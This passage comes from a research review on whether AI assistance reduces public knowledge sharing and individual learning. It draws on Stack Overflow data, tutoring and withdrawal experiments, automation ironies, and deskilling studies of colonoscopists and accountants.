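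By contrast, a study of Reddit, a site with thousands of discussion communities, found no clear decline in requests for help. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 26 communities that offer practical advice, on matters such as law, money and computer trouble, with 90 hobby communities over the same months. They estimate that posts in the advice communities rose by 5% after ChatGPT's release, and they rule out any fall larger than 3.4%. When they repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they still found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because trends in different types of community were already diverging.

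Ibrahim and Zaki object that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of anything else that affected only Stack Overflow. This is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 25%, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI caused much of the later collapse. Their main comparison ends in May 2023, when people were still taking up ChatGPT, and it covers general advice rather than programming, at which ChatGPT was already fairly good.

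### Did the discussion disappear or move?

Even if programmers stopped asking questions in public, that wouldn't prove they have less knowledge in common. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count it. A Stack Overflow executive quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) similarly argues that critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for a loss of knowledge.

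In *Coding Alone?*, Jiang (2026) followed about 38,000 freelance programmers from 2019 to 2025 on GitHub, a site where people share and discuss code. Before AI coding tools began to spread in mid-2022, programmers tended to review and comment on other people's work more in quarters when they produced more. The link between output and public exchange then weakened by about 44%. Among 237 programmers who answered a survey, the link weakened after each took up AI, and it weakened more for heavier users. The exchanges that weakened most were those that AI can replace most directly, such as requests for information and help with faults. These results connect the change to AI use more closely than site-wide counts do, but Jiang couldn't observe private channels such as email either.

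When a discussion moves out of public view, the effect depends on who can still learn from it. In the model, the stock grows by λIe. If a programmer puts the same effort into a problem but explains the result only to a chatbot, the other people who used to learn from her no longer do, and the stock loses as much as if she had stopped thinking about the problem. According to KIberblick, the next person misses the date, the objections from other users and the warnings about incompatibility with newer versions that came with a public answer.

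An AI company could reverse this loss by training its systems on users' conversations, passing each lesson on to all its customers. This might pool knowledge better than a public website did. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that the knowledge would belong to the company, and that competitors and the public would have no access to the original discussion. None of these studies measures how much knowledge reaches other people this way.

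### Is effort elastic enough?

The effort elasticity is also unknown, and the prediction of a self-sustaining collapse depends on it being above 4. That is a strong requirement, since a 10% cut in the reward would have to reduce effort by more than a third. Kallel and El Louadi expect doctors, lawyers and engineers to react less sharply than other people, because licences, liability and reputation give them reasons to keep learning. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise note that compulsory medical training sets a minimum level of effort. Elasticity may be high where people learn only to get a result and nobody checks what they know.

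Researchers could learn more by comparing teams or firms that receive AI assistants at different times. Kallel and El Louadi propose such a study but acknowledge that it would measure how people's visible contributions change in the short run, whereas collapse depends on how their effort changes in the long run.

The threshold of 4 also depends on the assumption that public contributions fall in proportion to effort. In one extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let contributions vary with effort raised to a power β, and the threshold becomes 4/β. If halving effort cut contributions to a quarter, β would be 2, and an elasticity above 2 would be enough for a trap. If contributions fell proportionally less than effort, the threshold would be higher than 4.

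Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, find that a model of reasoning ability can also lose stability without any learning externality. They describe irreversible decline as a hypothesis, because studies haven't followed people for long enough. The same caution applies to a collapse of shared knowledge. But evidence of a low elasticity would rule out only the trap, because in the basic model better advice lowers the stock of shared knowledge at any elasticity.

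### Where does the saved effort go?

Each person in the model makes only one decision, so she can't spend the effort she saves on another problem, as real people can. Kallel and El Louadi argue that if people regularly moved on to harder problems and passed on what they learned, shared knowledge could grow and the model's central mechanism would fail. They add that the model leaves out new skills, such as framing a problem for an AI system or judging its output.

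*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to support this. The researchers used an AI system to sort Stack Overflow questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 6.7%, and advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%.

But if those percentages held across the whole site, KIberblick's counts imply that the number of advanced questions fell from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, even though their share rose. By then, programmers had stopped asking nearly all of the easy questions and most of the hard ones in public. They may have put the saved effort into more ambitious software, which a count of questions doesn't measure.

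AI might also make each unit of effort more useful to others. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of an assistant that helps a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. Acemoglu and colleagues model a similar effect by letting more accurate AI also pool knowledge better. They show that the stock of knowledge still falls towards zero as accuracy rises without limit, unless pooling improves quickly enough. The more elastic effort is, the faster pooling has to improve to prevent this.

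### Can AI supply the missing knowledge?

Kallel and El Louadi think the model's weakest assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has given biologists many new results that anyone can use. By late 2026, AI systems had also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A proved theorem counts as general knowledge, and it doesn't go out of date.

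Acemoglu and colleagues address this possibility in an extension on AI-generated data. They accept that AI can discover new things where a machine can check the results, as in games, the search for faster algorithms and formal proofs. They add a fixed amount of AI-generated knowledge, τ, in every period:

X(t+1) = [Σ² + (X(t) + λIe + τ)^(−1)]^(−1)

The stock of knowledge now grows even when nobody makes an effort, so the worst outcome is a low level of knowledge instead of none. More accurate advice still lowers the stock, and more AI-generated knowledge raises it. The paper concludes that its main results hold as long as AI can't fully replace the knowledge that people produce.

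How reassuring this is depends on the size of τ, the AI's own contribution to the stock. In the invented community, people contributed 4 in each period before AI arrived. If AI also contributed 4, the stock would stay at 4 or slightly above, however little anyone learned. With advice of accuracy 8, the share of decisions that succeed would then stay at about 95%, instead of 43%. Better advice would still lower the stock slightly because people would contribute less, but their decisions would be better than before AI. The model also holds τ fixed as advice becomes more accurate, although progress in AI might well increase both.

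The answer therefore probably differs between fields. AI can add a lot in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to add less where checking is slow or expensive, because AI systems may then recycle their own output instead of learning about the world.

The model is also too optimistic in assuming that everyone absorbs the community's general knowledge without effort. A real doctor needs years to learn existing medical knowledge. If AI advice also discouraged that kind of study, people could lose general knowledge that was still correct and freely available.

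### Older experts and their successors

The writer Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out older people. Everyone in it learns only to solve her own problem, but real communities include experienced people who mainly teach others and maintain what the community knows. Robbins borrows the idea from anthropologists who attribute long human lives partly to grandmothers' help in raising children. These experienced people aren't seeking answers to their own problems, so AI advice gives them no reason to stop. Their contribution would enter the formula as another fixed addition, like τ, and the stock could no longer fall to zero.

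Robbins is right about the formula, but the addition stays fixed only if new experts replace the old ones. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. On the sites where AI answers questions best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half after ChatGPT's release, while the number of committed regulars barely changed. If that continued, the regulars would maintain the stock for a while, but too few newcomers would be there to replace them when they left.

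Other studies suggest that experts respond to incentives too. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that users with more than 100 previous posts cut their posting by about 15%, reducing their answers more than their questions. They suggest that answering brings less recognition when fewer people visit the site. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports on a study of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors in which high-reputation users withdrew at an accelerating rate. The studies disagree about whether beginners or experts are leaving faster. If beginners leave first, the community still has experts who could train new ones, but if experts leave first, it may lose the people Robbins relies on to prevent a collapse.

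## Does help that improves results reduce learning?

In the model of shared knowledge, people who put less effort into a problem are assumed to learn less from it. Experiments can check this assumption for individuals. The most direct method is a *withdrawal test*, in which researchers take the help away and compare people's performance with that of people who never had it. In some recent tests, people who had help from AI learned less, and in others they learned more.

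### Why practice scores and learning come apart

Practising a task produces finished work and also teaches the person doing it. A student who copies the answers finishes the exercise but may be unable to solve the same problems the next day.

One reason is that recalling something, which psychologists call retrieval practice, makes it easier to remember later. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they could recall. Five minutes later, the students who had reread the passage remembered more of it, 81% against 75%, so anyone who tested them only then would have concluded that rereading was the better method. But a week later they remembered less, 42% against 56%.

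Learning a skill also takes effort. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, argue that learners need repeated chances to reason, try strategies, correct their mistakes and absorb how a problem is structured. An assistant that supplies the answer can remove all these chances. But some effort teaches nothing useful. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a pilot where programmers had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Only 60% of those without AI finished in time, partly because several got stuck on basic Python syntax unrelated to the library. An assistant that handled the syntax might have left them more time to learn the library.

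Learners also need feedback to find out which of their ideas are wrong. An AI system can point out a mistake within seconds and explain it, which few teachers can do for thirty students at once. It can also fix a mistake before the student notices it.

### What happens when the help disappears?

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of help on nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a mathematics teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

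The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their notes and textbook. Others also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a guided tutor based on the same model. Its instructions included teachers' solutions, lists of common mistakes, and a rule to give hints but never the full answer. The table gives scores out of 100. For the two AI groups, each score is the average for students without AI plus the estimated effect.

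| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Compared with students who used a textbook, those with the chatbot scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower on the exam. Those with the guided tutor scored 127% higher in practice but almost the same on the exam, so they learned no more than the textbook group.

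Students with the chatbot most often just asked for the answer. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its faulty reasoning lowered students' practice scores, but the researchers found no sign that it affected their scores on the matching exam questions. Students were probably copying the solutions without reading them closely, because a wrong method they had studied should have misled them in the exam too.

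Students took the exam at the end of the same session, so the study measures what they had learned within minutes. Practice scores also counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason to copy. Unlike the chatbot, the tutor both had the correct solutions and withheld them, so the trial can't show how much each difference mattered.

Help could also make people give up sooner once it is gone. Grace Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports three online trials with 1,222 American adults. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that had been given the fraction answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and their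 pay didn't depend on their answers.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial had a serious flaw. To remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying. The rule removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so the AI group kept more weak students. In the second trial, the researchers used a short test before the AI was available, and the two groups then lost similar shares. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the smaller figure is the better estimate for fractions.

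The evidence on giving up is weaker. In the second trial, the difference in skipping was small enough that it could be due to chance. The difference was clearer in the reading trial, where people who had used AI skipped 8% of the problems and the others skipped almost none.

After the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 77% for the group without AI. This suggests that asking for answers lowered their scores, but participants chose how to use the assistant. People who had the assistant but never used it solved 89%, well above the group without AI, although neither had received any help. These non-users were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the groups had scored about the same on the easy first test. The people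 who asked for answers may have been less able or less determined.

Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. That half averaged 50% on a quiz taken afterwards without AI, compared with 67% for the others, according to InfoQ (2026). The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.

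The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them alone, which probably taught them this skill. They also reported learning more. In the Turkish trial, by contrast, students with the chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so people can't always tell when help is reducing their learning.

In Shen and Tamkin's trial, AI didn't make people significantly faster on average, though everyone who had it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without it did not. The researchers told participants to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, so they had little reason to learn the library for its own sake. The Turkish trial, where practice scores rose a great deal, is therefore the better example of good results hiding a loss of learning.

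### People who learned from the help

Software failures in an ordinary workplace have let researchers test how people perform when help is withdrawn. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-service agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. It suggested replies during text chats, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the less skilled and less experienced gained most.

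When the assistant stopped working, as it sometimes did, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they had it. This gain was larger among agents who had used it longer and among those who had followed its suggestions closely. They seem to have learned from it, which is the opposite of what happened with the Turkish chatbot.

The assistant was trained on the company's conversations, including those of its best agents, so it showed newcomers hundreds of good replies to real customers. The agents also had to read each suggestion and decide whether it suited the customer. The findings concern speed at one fairly routine job and don't show whether agents could handle a kind of problem no one had seen before.

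Calculators have a much longer record, and two meta-analyses of classroom studies count in their favour. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and that average pupils often improved them. In the fourth grade, however, when children are nine or ten, sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators* (Ellington, 2003) found clear improvements when pupils could also use calculators in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed but showed no harm.

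Tests taken after calculators were withdrawn therefore mostly showed no loss of skill, and some showed gains. That is still strong evidence against the idea that help always weakens the skill it supports. But most of these pupils were also learning to calculate by hand, and a calculator leaves them to decide which sum to do. A chatbot can read the question, choose the method and write out the answer. Calculators are also reliable, whereas the chatbot in Turkey was wrong half the time.

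### Can AI tutors teach?

Trials of AI tutors usually report results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to a score higher than about 60% of the class.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor built into the Khan Academy learning site, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The schools used Khanmigo in daily remedial mathematics lessons, with the tutor set to coach students rather than give answers. Scores rose slightly, by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or an estimated 0.14 for students who took an active part all year. These gains resemble those from Khan Academy without the AI tutor, so the practice exercises may account for most of the improvement.

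A large university trial found a clearer benefit. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) invited instructors to design their own AI tools for courses in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Some built coaches that answered a question with another question, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using the tools at once and which would wait at least a term. Scores in supervised exams without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when they compared classes, and by 0.32 when they compared individual students.

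The true class-level gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.5. The researchers excluded ten sets of class results because students could have used AI in the exam, which was sensible but not planned in advance. More importantly, students in the waiting classes could still use ordinary chatbots. The trial therefore shows that a carefully designed tool can be better than what students were already doing, which may have included a lot of copying. It doesn't compare learning with AI to learning without it.

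*StudentBench* (2026) included people who had no tutoring. It found that AI tutors and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. The AI tutors planned the lessons and wrote the practice problems with little guidance from the researchers.

Another trial, at a large American public university, found harm from an AI tutor. Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, assigned 30 instructors and their 2,379 students to courses with or without the tutor. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but that result was only weakly significant. Students with access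 to the tutor also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

About 74% of students' requests to this tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. Jing Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have replaced useful parts of the course. Homework scores were also flat or lower, so students did no better even with the tutor's help. The trial is therefore evidence that an AI tutor can fail, but only indirect evidence that successful help reduces learning. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts the trial with another study by the same researcher, which hinted that a little AI-powered practice might help struggling middle schoolers with mathematics.

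Li and colleagues attribute their better result to letting instructors design the tools. That can't be the whole explanation, because the instructors in Jing Liu's trial also chose the tutor's course materials and could set it to explain directly or to guide students. But they had less freedom because they were all adapting the same product. The trials also measured different things. A supervised exam tests what students know without help, while a final grade may also depend on whether they handed in their work.

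### What separates help that teaches from help that replaces?

People seem to learn more from hints than from full answers, but a full answer may also teach someone who goes on to study it. The Turkish trial and the habits of Grace Liu's participants both support the first point. Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern when they watched recordings of the programmers who had AI. Four people who let the assistant write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. But two people who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people sorted themselves into them, so the scores are only suggestive.

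Better evidence for that comes from *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), a study of 274 people practising mathematics. People who received help from ChatGPT, which included worked solutions, improved by 17%, compared with less than 2% for people with no help.

What people do before and after receiving an answer may affect their learning more than whether they receive one. Wu and colleagues studied 124 adults who practised logic puzzles for 20 minutes. Some had no AI. Others could have an AI reveal where one object in the puzzle belonged, in exchange for either a smaller or a larger fraction of a point. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. Once the researchers took this into account, the number of times people asked made no difference.

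The randomised part of the experiment gives weaker support. Between the first and last rounds, people without AI sped up by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, people with expensive help by 1.66, and people with cheap help by 1.32. We would expect this order if help reduced learning, but the differences could easily be due to chance. In the last round, all three groups were equally accurate, but those who had had cheap help were slower.

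*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested whether students benefit from having to read on their own before using an AI tutor. The 334 university students in the study were paid for good exam results. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations compared with a textbook alone. Students who could use the tutor whenever they liked scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read on their own first.

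This is the hardest result to reconcile with the Turkish one, but the students' motives may explain the difference. Fischer's students were studying for an exam and would be paid for how well they did on it, so copying an answer gained them nothing. The Turkish students earned marks for the practice itself, Shen and Tamkin's programmers were under time pressure, and Grace Liu's participants were paid the same however they did. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by giving people the same tool and varying only what they are rewarded for. If it is right, a chatbot that teaches students who want to understand the material could also do the work for students who only want to finish.

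It would also limit what better design can achieve. In Turkey, a teacher and another staff member watched each class to make sure students didn't open other programs. But a student at home who is tired of hints can switch to a chatbot that gives answers. Grace Liu and colleagues therefore expect changes such as tutors that only ask questions to be "band-aids", and want developers to train AI systems to care about users' long-term abilities. Li's results are more encouraging, since those students could use other chatbots throughout and still learned more. Schools can also change what they reward by giving more weight to supervised exams, as long as students know while they practise that an exam is coming.

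### From minutes to generations

Most of this evidence covers very short periods. Grace Liu's participants lost access to the assistant after roughly ten minutes and took the test immediately. Shen and Tamkin's experiment took about an hour. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found more than 800 academic papers relevant to AI in schools as of October 2025, but only 20 had strong evidence about cause and effect. Most of those 20 measured short-term outcomes, and results were mixed when students worked without AI.

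A loss that appears within minutes could fade by the next day, since part of it might be annoyance at losing a useful tool rather than a missing skill. It could also grow, as the gap did in the rereading experiment, where the easier method looked better at first. Gains might fade too. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave students a delayed test after mathematics practice. The most promising results came when the AI was part of exercises that students had to master, but even those gains were only marginally significant and came mainly from material they had practised.

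Small losses in early learning might compound over years, because a student who never understood fractions will struggle with algebra. People might also adapt. A programmer who did badly on a quiz after an hour with a library could learn it properly in her second week, when something breaks and the assistant can't fix it. None of the trials followed people long enough to show which happens more often.

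Even a lasting loss needn't lead to collapse. In the craft example, if AI help cut the yearly gain from practice by 17%, the skill stock would settle at 83 instead of 100. A tutor that increased learning would raise it above 100. These figures show only what sort of change to expect, because an exam score in one school doesn't measure a society's yearly gain in skill.

Companies' records of how people use AI cover far more people than any experiment, but they show little about learning. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) points out that these records capture the tasks people do with AI and what they produce, but not whether they get better at doing those tasks alone. Fan concludes that current measurements can't show whether AI is weakening skill development across a population.

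People who learn without AI are also becoming harder to find. In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. When this happens, researchers end up comparing different amounts or kinds of AI use instead of comparing people with and without AI.

The trials have another limit that longer follow-up wouldn't remove, because they changed how some people learned but left the rest of society as it was. The Turkish teachers who wrote solutions and lists of common mistakes for the guided tutor had learned their mathematics before chatbots existed. Li's instructors had all taught their courses before, and the customer-service assistant drew on what skilled agents already knew. In each case, good AI help depended on people who had become experts without AI. Such trials can measure how well students learn with that support, but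 not how well those students could later teach others.

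## Do experts lose judgement they stop exercising?

Most of those trials tested people who were learning something new. Experts may also lose abilities when automation takes over tasks they used to do themselves. Researchers have looked for this loss in doctors, accountants and pilots. They have mostly measured particular skills, such as spotting a growth on a screen, and rarely measured judgement in cases that no rule settles.

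### Routine skill and judgement

A routine skill is the ability to respond correctly to a familiar kind of situation. Researchers can test it because they know the right answer. One example, though a difficult one, is noticing a growth during a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Deciding whether to remove a small growth from a frail patient of 85 takes judgement, because removal carries risks and she may not live long enough to benefit.

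Judgement often depends on routine skill. An accountant who has never worked out a tax figure by hand may not notice when her software produces an implausible one. But experts who lose a routine skill don't necessarily lose their judgement, since a doctor could become worse at spotting growths and remain just as good at deciding what to do about them.

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) uses three terms from medical education. *Deskilling* is the decline of an ability through disuse, *never-skilling* is failing to acquire it, and *mis-skilling* is acquiring a flawed ability that looks like the real one. Comparing experts before and after they start using a tool can reveal only deskilling, because newcomers who have always had the tool have no earlier performance to compare. Never-skilling may matter more to a society in the long run, because people can usually relearn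 a lost skill faster than beginners can learn it, and if newcomers to a profession never learn a skill, eventually nobody will be able to teach it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plant operators, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central difficulty. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. It often fails because something unusual has happened, so the operator faces the hardest cases with less recent practice than before automation.

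Bainbridge thought lack of practice affected both physical control and thinking. Operators who adjust a process every day make small, well-timed corrections, but they tend to overcorrect when out of practice. People also recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn to handle unusual situations by trying something and seeing the result. Watching a machine gives them little of this practice, and nobody can watch a display closely for long when almost nothing happens on it.

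She also noticed that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had gained by running the process by hand, which the next generation would not have done. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice. Simulators could provide some practice, but only for faults that somebody had foreseen.

Automation can make a plant safer even if its operators lose skill. Suppose operators face 100 emergencies and mishandle 10. An automatic system then deals safely with 95 of them and leaves the 5 hardest to operators who are out of practice, and who mishandle 2. The operators' failure rate has risen from 10% to 40%, but the number of accidents has fallen from 10 to 2. The rise in the failure rate overstates how much skill the operators have lost, because they now handle only the hardest cases.

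### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known recent evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during the examination. The clinics used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations in the three months or so before it arrived with those in the three months after.

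The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with high detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. All 19 doctors in the study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

| | Unaided, before AI arrived | Unaided, after AI arrived | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

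Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. If AI caused this, the doctors became noticeably worse at an important task within months.

Other researchers soon questioned this explanation, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* collects several of their objections. The study included only 19 doctors, and although most did worse after AI arrived, four did better. The patients examined later were also slightly younger and more often male. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients, and that reason also affects how likely a doctor is to find an adenoma.

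The doctors may also have been busier. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Poland had suspended its national screening programme, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tiredness or lack of time could explain the fall. Knowing how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out would help to test this, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of these withdrawal times.

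Two other measures didn't fall significantly, which is a further objection to the claim that doctors lost skill. One of them is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas found per examination still dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, also about a fifth, and narrowly missed statistical significance. More reassuringly, doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before, although these are so rare that the study could easily have missed a change.

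The column for examinations with AI raises another doubt. Doctors using the software found adenomas less often than they had before the clinics introduced it, though the difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a change in the kind of patient would lower detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with unaided doctors whom AI had already made less attentive. Either way, the Polish clinics are a poor example of good results hiding a loss, because their results with AI weren't clearly better than before.

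### Did the doctors forget, or stop looking?

Osmani doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Two gastroenterologists, Levartovsky and Kopylov, describe one such habit in a letter to the journal (2025). They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping, and infer that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. A doctor who kept this habit when working without AI would miss growths she was still able to recognise.

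In a letter printed alongside the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably handles part of a task, doctors practise that part less and may give more attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. Their judgement might then improve while their unaided detection declined. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Their suggestion is plausible, but the Polish study didn't measure whether doctors improved at anything else. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

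Two larger studies have since found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The margin of error is wide enough that the data are also consistent with a true fall to about 23%.

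The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on some days and not others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. A temporary decline would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it much.

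In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 examinations over three years at a hospital with AI in half its examination rooms. Unaided detection didn't fall, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) adds that the study covered 53 doctors and that the researchers did not assign patients at random. The doctors might have improved through ordinary experience over the three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

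The same difficulty affects the evidence on beginners. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found growths in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rates before and after AI were practically the same. But these doctors had gained about 17 months of experience in between, so they might have improved more if they had never used AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six people.

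*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that researchers need more studies to confirm the effect (*Is AI ruining our skills?*, 2026).

### The accountants who lost their software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines a rare case in which an employer removed a tool that staff had relied on for years. The employer was a Finnish firm that kept accounts for other businesses. Part of its work was to spread the cost of things like machinery over the years of their use, which accountants call depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation in its tax return, so someone has to track the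 difference from year to year.

The firm used a specialised program that did this automatically. It contained no AI in the modern sense, but it was so reliable that the accountants stopped thinking about what it did. They rarely opened the feature that explained its reasoning. On courses about changes in tax law, they felt the changes concerned the software more than them. In 2015 the firm replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify its IT systems. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* that staff had used the old program for seven years, although the earlier paper says more than a decade.

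Staff then struggled to calculate and report depreciation themselves. They had also been unable to specify what the new system should do. "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically," one accountant said. The firm left out one of the old system's functions because someone had described it as a luxury feature, but it was a necessary step in the accounts. Nobody noticed for two years, until the balance sheet failed to add up.

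This is closer to judgement than spotting growths is. The staff couldn't perform a calculation, but they also didn't know it was needed, and they had no rule or warning to alert them. An accountant's judgement also includes checking whether a figure makes sense and interpreting tax law that offers little practical guidance.

The evidence that experts lost skill is weaker than the story suggests. The 2018 study found only three people who had worked with both systems. One accountant had forgotten how to do the work by hand. Another had joined the task after the program arrived and had never learned, so hers is a case of never-skilling. The later paper draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, some of them from outside the firm, and includes a third accountant who was struggling. But the researchers didn't test anyone's skill before or after, and people may remember their old abilities as better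 than they were.

The staff did recover. They read the regulations, copied the old program's forms into spreadsheets and checked new calculations against its records. They wrote manuals, took courses and paid the program's maker for advice on the hardest cases. But they depended on knowledge that somebody else had kept. If every firm had relied on the same program and its maker had closed, relearning would have been much harder.

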